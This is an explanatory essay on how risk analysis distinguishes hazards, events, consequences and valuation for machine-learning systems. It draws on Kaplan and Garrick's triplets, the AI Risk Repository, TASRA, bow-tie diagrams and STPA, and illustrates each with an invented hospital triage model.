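# Hazardous events, their consequences and their valuation in risk analysis of machine-learning systems

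## What a risk analysis contains

Risk analysis is the systematic study of what can go wrong in an activity or a system, how likely it is, and what would follow. Its quantitative form took shape in the nuclear industry. *Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Complex Systems*, a thesis on emergency management, identifies a reactor safety study issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 as the first modern application to a large technological system. Organisations that build or buy machine-learning systems (programs that learn from examples how to classify, predict or rank) now carry out risk analyses too. They usually list risks and then rank them. Whether the ranking is meaningful depends on what kinds of things are on the list, how they are related, and how the analyst weighs one bad outcome against another.

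In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word "risk". The committee gave up after four years, and its final report suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

### Three questions and a set of triplets

One definition did catch on. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is then the whole set:

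R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

On this definition, risk is a table rather than a single number. A scenario is a sequence that leads from a hazard through one or more events to consequences. To find the scenarios, Kaplan advised analysts to first write down the "as planned" scenario, S₀, in which everything goes right. Every risk scenario departs from S₀ at some initiating event and continues to an end state.

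In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department installs a machine-learning model that ranks waiting patients by urgency. The model, trained on the records of past patients, uses each new patient's age, complaint and vital signs to propose a place in the queue, which a triage nurse may accept or change. About 5,000 patients a year arrive in urgent need. As planned, the model ranks such a patient near the top and treatment starts in time. Two scenarios depart from this plan. In both, the model ranks an urgent patient too low, but the nurse notices the error in only one.

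| Scenario | Urgent patients a year | Extra wait | Share of urgent patients who wait at least this much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 4,700 | none | 100% |
| Model ranks too low, nurse corrects | 225 | 12 minutes | 6.0% |
| Model ranks too low, nurse accepts | 75 | 2 hours | 1.5% |

The last column follows Kaplan and Garrick, who order the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. The sums form a staircase when plotted against damage, and Kaplan and Garrick call a smooth line through it the risk curve.

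### The terms

The table separates several things that people treat as one in everyday speech. A *hazard* is a source or condition that could cause harm. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone in a rowing boat and to a passenger on a liner, although the risk is great for the first and small for the second. In the hospital, a hazard might be a set of training records that includes very few patients from one group. A *hazardous event* is an occurrence through which a hazard can lead to harm, such as the model ranking an urgent patient too low.

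A *consequence* is what follows from a hazardous event, described before anyone judges how bad it is. One example is a two-hour delay in treatment, which can be measured with a clock. *Harm* is a consequence that leaves a person, a group, an institution or the environment worse off. The same delay can disable a stroke patient but leave a patient with benign chest pain unharmed. *Valuation* is the judgement of how bad a consequence is compared with others. *Severity* is the result of that judgement on a scale, which may be as rough as "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic".

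Valuation differs from the other terms because data on the model cannot settle it. In Kaplan's account, a decision needs a set of options, an evaluation of each option's outcomes, and a value judgement on each outcome. Quantitative risk analysis supplies only the evaluation of outcomes. Different parties to a public decision will value the same outcome differently because it affects their interests differently.

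*Likelihood* is the probability or frequency of an event or consequence within a stated period. A figure such as "1.5%" is meaningless without "of urgent patients" or "per year". Kaplan also distinguished frequency, which one could in principle count by repeating the situation many times, from probability, which expresses how much confidence the evidence justifies. The hospital needs both, because nobody knows before the model has run for a year that there will be 75 long waits. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition therefore replaces the single figure pᵢ with a probability curve over the possible frequencies, so that an analyst can report, for example, 90% confidence that there will be no more than 120 long waits a year.

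### Expected loss

*Expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For one urgent patient, with the loss measured in hours of extra waiting:

(0.045 × 0.2) + (0.015 × 2) = 0.009 + 0.030 = 0.039 hours

That is just over two minutes per patient, or 195 hours a year across 5,000 patients. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that the unit of an expected loss follows from the units of its parts. Engineers often state the damage in money, which gives a result in euros per year.

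The expected loss is a convenient figure, but it hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. Suppose a rival model makes no mistakes in ordinary times, but once in ten years a fault delays 390 urgent patients by five hours each. That is 1,950 hours in ten years, or 195 hours a year, the same expected loss as the first model's steady delays. Kaplan and Garrick argued that the mean of the curve is not the risk. For this reason they found the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence".

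Adding up hours also hides how long each wait was, because it treats ten waits of twelve minutes as equal to one wait of two hours. That is already a valuation, and a bad one for a patient with a stroke. Some losses can't be expressed in hours at all. Kaplan and Garrick allowed the damage xᵢ to be a vector, with separate components for losses such as life and property, and Kaplan's later list of possible components included reputation. Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much of one component is worth how much of another.

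### What ISO and NIST mean by risk

Two official definitions of risk are common among people who manage AI systems. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, defines it as a measure that combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences.

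The ISO definition is broader because an "effect" can be welcome or unwelcome. Kaplan and Garrick imagined an heir who will receive either one million dollars or two, without yet knowing which. They called this uncertainty without risk because the heir cannot lose anything. Under the ISO definition, it is a risk if the heir has plans that depend on the sum. The definition does not specify whose objectives count. The hospital may want a shorter average wait while each patient wants treatment in time, and a model can shorten the average wait while delaying treatment for a few patients. The definition also gives no rule for measuring the effect.

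NIST's definition is closer to the triplets because it includes both likelihood and consequence. But it doesn't specify how to combine them (multiplication is one of several ways) or which occurrence in a chain is "the event". An analyst could take the event to be the model's mistake, the nurse's failure to catch it, or the start of the long wait. Each has a probability and consequences of some magnitude, so each qualifies as a risk, though all three may occur in a single patient's case. Neither definition requires the analyst to keep risks separate from one another.

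### Complete, finite and disjoint

The triplet definition does oblige the analyst to do so, although Kaplan and Garrick put the requirement in a footnote. They explained that a scenario is really a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every kind and size, each with slightly different damage. The analyst should choose the categories so that no event falls into more than one. In practice, one case often has to represent its whole category. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, call this case a reference accident scenario.

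Grouping scenarios into categories also answers the objection that a finite list cannot cover the infinitely many ways the future can unfold. Critics of the reactor safety study had raised this objection, saying they did not trust the analysis because it left out scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that every alternative to a reactor needs a risk analysis with the same limitation, so the objection cannot favour one option over another. They also proposed adding a category, "other", for every scenario not yet on the list. Its probability can be estimated from the fact that no such scenario has happened so far. That fact is some evidence of a low probability for a type of plant that has operated for many years, but very little for a model in its first month at a hospital.

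If the list of scenarios is part of the definition of risk, a system's risk changes with the team analysing it, because two competent teams with different methods will produce different lists. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, therefore took the particular list out of the definition and treated it as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios that belongs to the problem. A usable list then divides the true set into categories that must be complete (every possible course of events falls into one), finite (someone can work through them) and disjoint (no course of events falls into two).

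It is hard to make a list of scenarios both complete and free of overlap. Haimes's method of hierarchical holographic modeling produces a diagram whose boxes hold the actions and results that make up success. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012) also treats each box as the set of scenarios in which something in it fails, so the boxes together contain every way of failing. But a scenario in which actions from two boxes fail belongs to both, so the analyst still has to remove the overlap.

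Completeness may be unattainable anyway. In *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) reviewed assessments that must cover many thousands of years. They distinguished completeness from the less demanding "comprehensiveness", meaning enough coverage to judge safety conclusively, but found no accepted interpretation of comprehensiveness. One interpretation they suggested is covering every scenario that violates a performance target. In the hospital, this would mean identifying every way an urgent patient can wait longer than the permitted time, which staff can at least try to do.

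Disjointness matters because of an elementary rule of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the last term vanishes only when A and B cannot happen together. The expected loss above was a plain sum, and it was correct because no patient's visit belongs to two rows of the table. Comparison needs the same condition. If the losses under two headings are partly the same losses, the larger figure does not show that its heading adds more to the total.

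### Five entries that are not five risks

Suppose that instead of such a table, the hospital has a list with five entries: unrepresentative training data, lower accuracy for one patient group, overreliance by nurses, delayed treatment, and loss of public trust. All five are sensible worries, and published lists of AI risks contain similar entries.

Unrepresentative training data is a hazard. It exists before the first patient arrives, and it would harm no patient if the hospital never switched the model on. Lower accuracy for one patient group is also a standing condition, but of the finished model, and quite possibly results from the unrepresentative data. It is a rate over many patients; the event that can occur on a given day is the model ranking a particular patient too low. Overreliance by nurses is a habit. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk, half symbolically, as hazard divided by safeguards,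 and a nurse who checks the ranking is a safeguard. Overreliance weakens that safeguard, which makes a ranking error more likely to reach the patient but does not cause the error.

Delayed treatment is at the other end of the scenario, since it is a consequence for a patient. Loss of public trust comes even later. It is a harm to the hospital as an institution, it probably takes many delays and some publicity, and nobody can express it in hours. The list omits the example's central hazardous event, which is the model ranking an urgent patient too low.

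A single patient's two-hour wait can therefore fall under four entries at once and contribute to the fifth. Apart from the short delays that nurses correct, there are 75 long waits a year, totalling 150 hours. Suppose 50 of them affect the less well represented group and would not have happened with better training data. An analyst who scores each entry separately will then count 100 hours under training data, the same 100 under lower accuracy, 150 under overreliance (a nurse who checked would have caught all 75 errors) and 150 under delayed treatment. The entries add up to 500 hours, although patients waited only 150. Overreliance also appears 50% worse than training data, even though all 100 hours counted under training data are also counted under overreliance.

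Each of the four figures, taken alone, is a correct measure of how much waiting involves that entry in some way. Kaplan's scenario trees show how to avoid the double counting. An analyst can sort scenarios by starting event or by end state, and either sorting can yield separate categories, though branches from different starting events may well meet in the same end state. The hospital's list mixes starting events, end states and some conditions in between, so the same wait appears in it repeatedly.

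## Why lists of machine-learning risks overlap

The hospital's staff could fix a list of five entries in an afternoon. Published lists of AI risks are longer, there are dozens of them, and their entries overlap both within and between lists. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database that brings many of these lists together. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*.

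### What the repository contains

The team looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, and left out lists that cover only one industry or one type of risk. Its search returned 17,288 records. Using software that predicts which records are relevant, the reviewers screened 7,945 of them, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations later added 31 more, for a total of 74. Five researchers copied the risks from these documents into 1,725 entries, keeping the original wording as far as they could.

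That figure counts overlapping entries rather than separate risks, although Slattery and colleagues call them "distinct" at one point. The researchers extracted both categories and subcategories, so "Privacy risks" can be one entry and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. Popular topics also recur across documents. Unfair discrimination or misrepresentation appears in 63% of them, so it has dozens of entries. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* describes an earlier edition with 777 entries from 43 documents. The number of entries has more than doubled since then, but that doesn't mean the number of separate risks has doubled.

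### One classification by cause, another by domain

The team needed a taxonomy, a set of defined categories, to organize the entries. It found two types in the source documents: some classify risks by how, when or why they arise, while others classify them by the specific hazard or harm, such as misinformation, and include little about causes. A single scheme could not cover both, because specific harms did not fit the causal categories, and the causal categories were too broad to be much use alone.

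Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies, each by revising an existing scheme whenever a sample of entries did not fit. The Causal Taxonomy classifies entries by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as "Privacy & security", and 24 subdomains within them. The researchers who categorized the entries could place 1,480 of the 1,725 (86%) in the first taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) in the second. Most of the others lacked detail or did not describe a risk. For example, one document listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

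The two taxonomies are most useful together, because risks in the same domain can have different causes. Of the entries about compromised privacy, the coders attributed 60% to AI systems, 26% to humans and 14% to neither alone or to no clear cause. Using both also lets readers separate similar cases within a domain. MIT Sloan contrasts a developer who deliberately trains a system on toxic content with a system that inadvertently shows such content to its users.

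However, the division between causes and effects is less clear than it sounds. Slattery and colleagues say in their summary that the Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by their effects, but its subdomains include governance failure, lack of transparency and competition between developers, which are conditions that may lead to harm. The paper also describes the taxonomy as a catalogue of "hazards and harms", which is more accurate.

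In the hospital's list, "unrepresentative training data" and "lower accuracy for one patient group" probably both belong in the subdomain for unequal performance across groups, because its description includes both biased training data and unequal outcomes. "Overreliance by nurses" clearly belongs in a separate subdomain. No subdomain fits "delayed treatment", although it is the only entry that every affected patient would notice.

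### How the coders dealt with overlap

One coder classified each entry and discussed doubtful cases with the team. The coders took each risk as its source presented it and tried not to infer anything more. If an entry fitted several levels of a causal factor, such as both before and after deployment, they marked it "Other". If it fitted several domains, such as AI-generated disinformation, which could go under misinformation or malicious use, they chose the most relevant one.

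These rules put each coded entry in one place in each taxonomy so that the percentages add up, but the underlying risks can still overlap. Slattery and colleagues say that their domains are not mutually exclusive. The Causal Taxonomy's categories are exclusive only because the difficult cases are coded as "Other". That category holds 20% of entries when they are sorted by who or what causes the risk, 30% when sorted by intention and 25% when sorted by timing. An entry about a nurse who accepts a model's mistake would belong there, since the nurse and the model create the risk together. So would an entry that doesn't say who was responsible.

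Coders must judge which domain is most relevant to a risk, and nobody knows how often two coders would choose the same one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users would classify risks the same way, and they recommend such a test. Their paper reports agreement only on the selection of documents, where two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial and on all of the full texts they both checked.

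Some disagreement can be expected. The coders at first had a variable named "cause", but dropped it because it seemed to include intention and timing as well. They also had to decide how to classify autonomous weapons. They placed them mainly under malicious use, reasoning that the harm from these weapons usually follows from a human decision. Another team could reasonably have placed them under lack of robustness, because they may malfunction like any other system.

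### Five kinds of overlap

Taxonomy researchers use *mutually exclusive* and *exhaustive* for the conditions that Kaplan and colleagues called disjoint and complete. Slattery and colleagues observed that many of their source taxonomies prioritize comprehensiveness over mutual exclusivity, while others are short and leave things out. They don't report how many taxonomies fall into each group, but the documents cover between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with an average of 8.

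"Overlap" covers several different relations between entries, and they need different treatment. The hospital could run into at least five.

| Kind of overlap | Test | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Two names for one risk | Does every scenario under either entry also fall under the other? | "Overreliance by nurses" and "uncritical acceptance of the ranking" |
| One entry contains another | Does every scenario under the narrower entry fall under the broader one, but not the reverse? | "Delayed treatment of stroke patients" and "delayed treatment" |
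| Entries use different attributes | Do the entries answer different questions, so that one scenario can answer both? | "Lower accuracy for one patient group" (whom the error affects) and "overreliance by nurses" (which safeguard fails) |
| One entry causes another | Would removing one entry make the other less likely? | "Unrepresentative training data" and "lower accuracy for one patient group" |
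| Two entries end in the same harm | Can one injury to one person count under both? | "Model ranks a patient too low" and "scanner out of order", when both hold up the same stroke patient |

Two entries can pass more than one of these tests. For example, lower accuracy and overreliance refer to different attributes and also lead to the same long waits.

A list of risks can include the same risk under two names. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies' annual reports disclose about AI, includes an experiment in which a model made up its own labels for 96 passages about AI risk. The model produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates, such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk". Even these are not exact synonyms, because generative AI is one type of AI, which makes the second label narrower.

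To test whether two entries overlap, an analyst has to compare the scenarios they cover, because comparing their wording is not enough. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which classifies the risks of AI agents at work, reports an average similarity of only 0.01 between the vocabularies of its categories, but acknowledges that categories may describe similar concepts in different words.

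The opposite mistake is to use one name for different risks. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking sensitive training data or to a person's freedom from government surveillance. An analyst who merges the two "privacy" entries as duplicates will lose one of the risks. In the hospital, one member of staff might use the word for patients' records and another for the monitoring of nurses. Psychologists call the two mistakes the jingle-jangle fallacies. With better definitions, analysts can merge synonyms into one entry and split an ambiguous name into two.

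**One entry contains another.** In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) tried to match one risk, the leakage of personal information, to seven other frameworks. They found four exact matches, two close ones and one narrow one. They work for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, and have an interest in showing that one audit can serve several frameworks.

The repository's subdomain on compromised privacy is supposedly an exact match, but it also covers systems that correctly infer private facts. A system that infers a person's illness from their shopping has not leaked anything. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list disclosure, memorisation and contamination between customers as the mechanisms for their risk, and none of these fits that case. The subdomain therefore seems to contain their risk. An auditor who relied on the match could test a system for leakage,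 find none, and wrongly mark the whole subdomain as checked.

Definitions can also deal with containment. The hospital could keep only "delayed treatment", or it could keep a separate entry for stroke patients and add one for all other delays. It can't add "delayed treatment" to the stroke entry, because that would count the stroke patients' delays twice.

Entries in a list of risks can overlap when they are defined by different attributes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists ethical risks under the headings "Misinformation Harms", "Malicious Use" and "Human-Computer Interaction Harms". The first refers to what the system produces, the second to what the user intends, and the third to how people use the system. If a fraudster has a chatbot give false investment advice in conversation, the case fits all three.

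Sorting risks by only one attribute is difficult. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises a taxonomy by Steimers and Schneider that sorts risks only by their source. The sources include hardware and task complexity, which are plausible starting points for a scenario, but also fairness and privacy, which sound more like things a scenario damages.

The remedy is to give each attribute its own column, as the repository does with its two taxonomies. In the hospital, one column might record the patient's group and another the safeguard that failed. Every long wait then has one value in each column, and each column adds up to 150 hours. Adding the two columns would count every wait twice.

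Entries in a list of risks can overlap because one causes another. The repository has a subdomain for competitive dynamics. According to its description, a race between developers increases the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems. Another subdomain covers systems that fail to perform reliably. If a developer's haste leads to a malfunction, the resulting harm falls under both subdomains, even though their definitions are clear.

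Better definitions cannot remove this overlap, because one risk affects the other. However carefully the hospital's staff define "training data" and "accuracy", the same 100 hours of waiting fall under both. Calling one a first-order risk and the other a second-order risk would only show the direction of the effect.

Two entries in a list can lead to the same harm. The repository's description of false information mentions a person harmed after a language model gives misleading advice about medical drugs. Its description of overreliance mentions trust in an AI system during a medical emergency. If someone follows false advice in an emergency and takes the wrong drug, the poisoning fits both entries because the false statement and the misplaced trust were both necessary for it to happen.

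Two entries double-count harm only when they include the same injury. If the model's error delays one patient and the broken scanner delays another, the entries share a type of harm but do not overlap, so the hospital can add the two delays. An analyst can assign a shared injury to one entry by convention, as the repository's coders did by choosing the most relevant category, but a different convention could assign it to the other.

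Turning every combination of entries into a category makes any list exclusive. For the 75 long waits, the hospital would have one category for poor training data with overreliance (50 waits, 100 hours) and another for some other model error with overreliance (25 waits, 50 hours). These add up to the correct total of 150 hours. But no category now gives a separate figure for the hours due to overreliance or to poor data, and the number of categories quickly becomes unmanageable. A list of n entries has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of one or more entries, which is 31 for the hospital's five entries and more than 16 million for the repository's 24 subdomains.

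### An attempt at exclusive categories

A more economical approach is to sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, did this for harms from AI at the scale of a whole society. They chose accountability as their attribute because it seemed likely to show where new risks might emerge and which policies could help. Their tree has five questions:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
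2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Did they act on behalf of a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If they did, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

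Critch and Russell based their classification on fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers use to trace a failure back through the conditions that could produce it. If the answers at each branch cover all the possibilities, the final categories do too. Type 1 also covers cases the other five types might miss, because those types depend on what the creators expected or intended, and unconnected companies may have no common intention. They criticise Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy, later the starting point for the repository's Causal Taxonomy, for presuming a unified intention.

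They also point out that exhaustive categories can be useless. For example, harms can be divided into those that happen on a prime-numbered day of the month and those that do not. These categories are exhaustive and don't overlap, but they don't help anyone prevent harm.

Critch and Russell claim that their taxonomy is exhaustive, but not that it is exclusive. It should also be exclusive if every question in its decision tree has only one answer, because each case then follows a single path.

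One of Critch and Russell's stories for Type 1 concerns a public algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers reject the people it flags, some of those people turn to theft, and their arrests seem to confirm the predictions. Under Type 2, Critch and Russell remark that this story already shows how a technology's effects can grow far beyond what its creators probably intended. The story falls under Type 1 only because the question about accountability comes first in the tree, and it would be Type 2 if the question about expected impact came first.

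A harm's type can also depend on when it is assessed. In the story for Type 4, a company's automated testing system learns to attract customers by making them create problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. If nobody at the company foresaw this, the harm starts as Type 3. It becomes Type 4 when some employees complain and the company carries on. Critch and Russell add that this kind of indifference makes all the previous types of harm more likely. Type 4 therefore helps to cause the earlier types, whatever the order of the questions used to classify them.

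The tree also has no rule for deciding who counts as a creator. Type 2 includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype, while under Type 5 Critch and Russell imagine someone repurposing a delivery drone's software so that the drone carries explosives. The tree's questions lead to Type 5 only if the person who modified the software counts as a creator. If "creators" means only the drone's original developers, the questions lead to one of the earlier types, because those developers meant no harm.

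The taxonomy's categories are exhaustive, but they become mutually exclusive only after an analyst has fixed whose intentions count and at what date. Each harm then has one category, and the analyst can add the categories up, which is an advantage over the repository's domains. The taxonomy is less detailed, however, because a list can cover every possible answer to the question of who is accountable without having an entry for a specific harm such as leaked medical records. When the repository's coders classified the taxonomy, they found material for only 4 of their 24 subdomains.

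### Where exclusive categories help and where they don't

Counting risks requires mutually exclusive categories. Slattery and colleagues attribute 38% of entries to human decisions and 42% to AI systems. They suggest, for example, that regulators could address the first group through training requirements and the second through technical standards. These percentages are shares of the entries in published documents. They do not measure how much harm each group does or how much each policy would prevent, and the harm may need both causes. Each of the hospital's 75 long waits needed both, so better training for nurses might have prevented all of them, and a perfect model certainly would have.

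Exclusive categories also make it easier to assign responsibility. If the data team and the nursing manager each own an entry that covers the same scenario, each may leave it to the other. One entry with one owner avoids that. But a single owner can be a mistake when two people could have prevented the harm. If the hospital files all 75 waits under "model error", the nursing manager has no reason to address overreliance.

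Overlap does little harm when a list is used to find risks. Slattery and colleagues, for example, recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. Reading the same scenario under two headings takes a reviewer a few extra minutes, but missing it could let a dangerous system through. Different readers also look for the same scenario in different places. A data scientist will look under training data, a nursing manager under overreliance and a patients' group under delayed treatment. If the list kept only one of these entries, the other readers would miss the scenario.

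Overlap becomes a problem when someone ranks the entries in a checklist. The repository does not record a risk's likelihood, severity or interactions with other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey that used the repository's categories, acknowledges that some of its risk areas overlap or interact. The hospital would do better to keep its overlapping list for safety meetings, where an extra heading may remind someone of a risk, and to use its table of scenarios whenever it needs a total.

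## Telling events from consequences

Before a table of scenarios can give the hospital correct totals, someone has to decide which part of each scenario is the event and which part is the consequence. Suppose that in one row the model ranks an urgent patient too low, and the patient waits two hours longer. The wait is the consequence in that row, but it can have effects of its own. A stroke patient may lose the use of an arm because of the wait, and then lose a job because of the arm. Someone studying job loss would therefore count the wait as one of the events.

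A short argument shows why the difficulty is general:

1. Harm comes at the end of a causal chain.
2. Every link in the middle is a consequence of what precedes it and an event for what follows.
3. So whether a link is an event or a consequence depends on where the analyst cuts the chain.

### Testing the argument on the triage model

In one possible case at the hospital, the training records include few patients from one group, so the model is less accurate for them. It ranks a stroke patient from the group too low, and a busy nurse accepts the ranking. The patient waits two hours longer and loses the use of an arm. The family complains, and people in the area trust the hospital less.

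The first premise is only roughly true. The injury is a harm, but it is not the last link in the chain, and the loss of trust may cause further injuries if people with chest pain start to stay at home. The analyst decides where the chain ends, and *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019), a mathematical framework for robots that monitor their own risks, makes that decision explicit. An analyst can mark an injury as "final", meaning that the model contains no way of reducing it, and these final items define the model's scope. An injury can stop being final when a way of reducing it appears, and Gleirscher gives the example of the airbag, which allowed engineers to reduce certain collision injuries. At the hospital, a new rehabilitation programme would give the analyst a reason to continue the chain past the injury.

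The second premise needs two corrections. Some links in the chain, such as overreliance and low accuracy for one group, are standing conditions rather than events. Links can also have more than one cause, as the long wait does, so the "chain" is one path through a network.

The conclusion still follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. "Event" and "consequence" are relative terms, like "parent" and "child". The same person can be both a parent and a child, but nobody can choose who their parents are. Similarly, the ranking error caused the wait and so comes before it, wherever the analyst draws the line between events and consequences. "Harm" is not relative in this sense, because a patient who loses an arm is worse off wherever the loss falls in the chain.

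The choice of event changes the figures. Each year the model ranks 300 urgent patients too low, which adds an average of 39 minutes to their waits. If the analyst instead takes the nurse's acceptance of a low ranking as the event, it happens only 75 times a year but adds two hours each time. The first choice accounts for all 195 hours of extra waiting and the second for only 150, because it leaves out the shorter delays of patients whose ranking a nurse corrected. A later event is therefore rarer and more serious, and choosing it can miss harm that branched off earlier.

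The choice of which step in the chain to treat as the event also changes what the analyst has to find out. In Gleirscher's comparison, the main task for a near-collision is to estimate how probable a collision is, while for a collision it is to estimate the consequences. If the hospital treats the ranking error as the event, it needs to know how often nurses catch errors. If it treats the long wait as the event, it needs a doctor's judgement of what two hours can do to a stroke patient.

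### One event in the centre: the bow tie

A bow-tie diagram fixes the cut by placing one event, the "top event", in the middle. Causes run into it from the left and consequences run out of it to the right, which gives the diagram its shape. It combines two older diagrams, a fault tree for the causes and an event tree for the consequences. The hospital would draw one in five steps:

1. Name the activity that could cause harm, here the ranking of patients by a model.
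2. Choose the top event, the moment when staff lose control over that activity. The obvious candidate is that the model ranks an urgent patient too low.
3. Write the possible causes on the left, such as few records for one group or a mistyped blood pressure.
4. Write the possible consequences on the right, such as a short wait, a long wait or a lasting injury.
5. Mark the barriers on each line. Testing the model's accuracy for each patient group belongs on the left because it prevents the top event. The nurse's check belongs on the right because it limits what follows.

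The result fits on one page, and both the data team and the nurses can find their own part in it. Each occurrence of the top event can also be tied to a date and a patient, so the hospital can count how often it happens.

The choice of top event is arbitrary. Suppose the hospital moves the top event one link to the right, to "an urgent patient is still near the bottom after the nurse has seen the ranking". The nurse's check is then to the left of the top event and counts as prevention. Overreliance, which had weakened a barrier against consequences, becomes one of the causes. A manager who funds prevention before recovery will now fund different measures, even though nothing in the department has changed.

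A diagram with a single central event also loses information about what caused each case. Suppose that poor training data causes 100 of the 300 ranking errors, and that nurses accept 50 of those because the patients' symptoms are unfamiliar to them too. They accept only 25 of the other 200. Because the diagram combines all 300 errors into one event, it assigns each the same 25% chance (75 in 300) of leading to a long wait. An analyst who used that figure would expect better data to prevent 25 long waits a year, when it would prevent 50.

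The remedy is to draw separate bow ties for the two types of error. Analysts can also link bow ties, so that a consequence in one is the top event of the next, and Gleirscher mentions software for managing large collections of them. Linked diagrams keep the information, but each link is again both a consequence and an event.

### From losses to states: System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and works backwards. It rests on a view of accidents that Leveson proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. She wanted explanations that go beyond assigning blame and include social and organizational structures. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas accordingly treat safety as a problem of control. They consider a chain of failures too narrow a picture, because parts can interact dangerously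 even when none of them has failed.

The method has four steps, which would look like this at the hospital:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts ask patients, staff and managers what they value, and turn each answer into a loss, such as "death or injury of a patient" or "loss of public trust". They then draw a boundary around the system and name its hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For the emergency department, one hazard is that an urgent patient waits longer than the permitted time.
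2. **Draw the control structure.** Managers direct nurses, nurses decide each patient's place in the queue, and information flows back to both. The model advises the nurses.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists the ways a control action can cause a hazard: it may be missing, present when it should not be, badly timed or out of order, or stopped too soon. A nurse who leaves an urgent patient near the bottom omits a necessary action, and one who moves the patient up after an hour acts too late.
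4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain why someone would act unsafely. A nurse may accept a low ranking because nobody has told the staff about the model's earlier errors.

A hazard in STPA is much closer to the harm than what is usually called a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are causes of hazards. By that rule, unrepresentative training data, lower accuracy and overreliance are causes too. They also recommend keeping the list of hazards to about seven to ten.

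Events are almost absent from these definitions, though an earlier version of the method included them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) used "Accident (Loss)" as a single term and defined it as an event that results in a loss. The 2018 handbook defines only the loss, partly to avoid the different words that industries use for accidents. Because a hazard is now a state, an analyst does not have to decide which event started it. For example, the department can reach the hazardous state if forty patients arrive at once, even with an accurate model and careful nurses.

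Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, resembles the triage model. It estimates premature infants' likelihood of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician makes the final decision. Rismani and colleagues report that the method revealed hazards that build up from several separate problems, and that it let them trace harms to the people who could reduce them. They base this on their own experience of carrying out the analyses, which is evidence that the method can work for AI but doesn't show how much it would miss.

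Leveson and Thomas use the boundary of the system to separate hazards from losses. They advise analysts to include in the system the parts over which its designers have some control, and give this control as the main reason for the separation. In their example of a nuclear plant, engineers can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it to a city, so the release is the hazard. This is a better reason for where to divide events from consequences than the one behind the choice of central event in a bow-tie diagram.

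But what counts as under control depends on who does the analysis. The firm that sells the triage model controls the software but not the nurses. For the firm, the hazardous state is a ranking with an urgent patient near the bottom, and a nurse who accepts that ranking is one of the worst-case conditions outside the system. The hospital counts the nurses as part of the system, so its hazardous state is the long wait, and both have applied the rule correctly. People can also dispute the list of losses. Rismani and colleagues point out that people traditionally used STPA where everyone agreed on what was unsafe, such as an aeroplane crash, whereas people disagree about many of the harms from AI.

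### First-order and second-order risks

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) divides risks at the boundary between the system and the world. First-order risks arise from choices made in conceiving, designing and implementing the system, and relate to the ways it can fail. Second-order risks arise when the results of those choices interact with the real world. The nine first-order risks concern matters such as training data, robustness and the difficulty of shutting a system down. The second-order risks concern safety, discrimination, security, privacy, the environment, the organization and other ethical issues.

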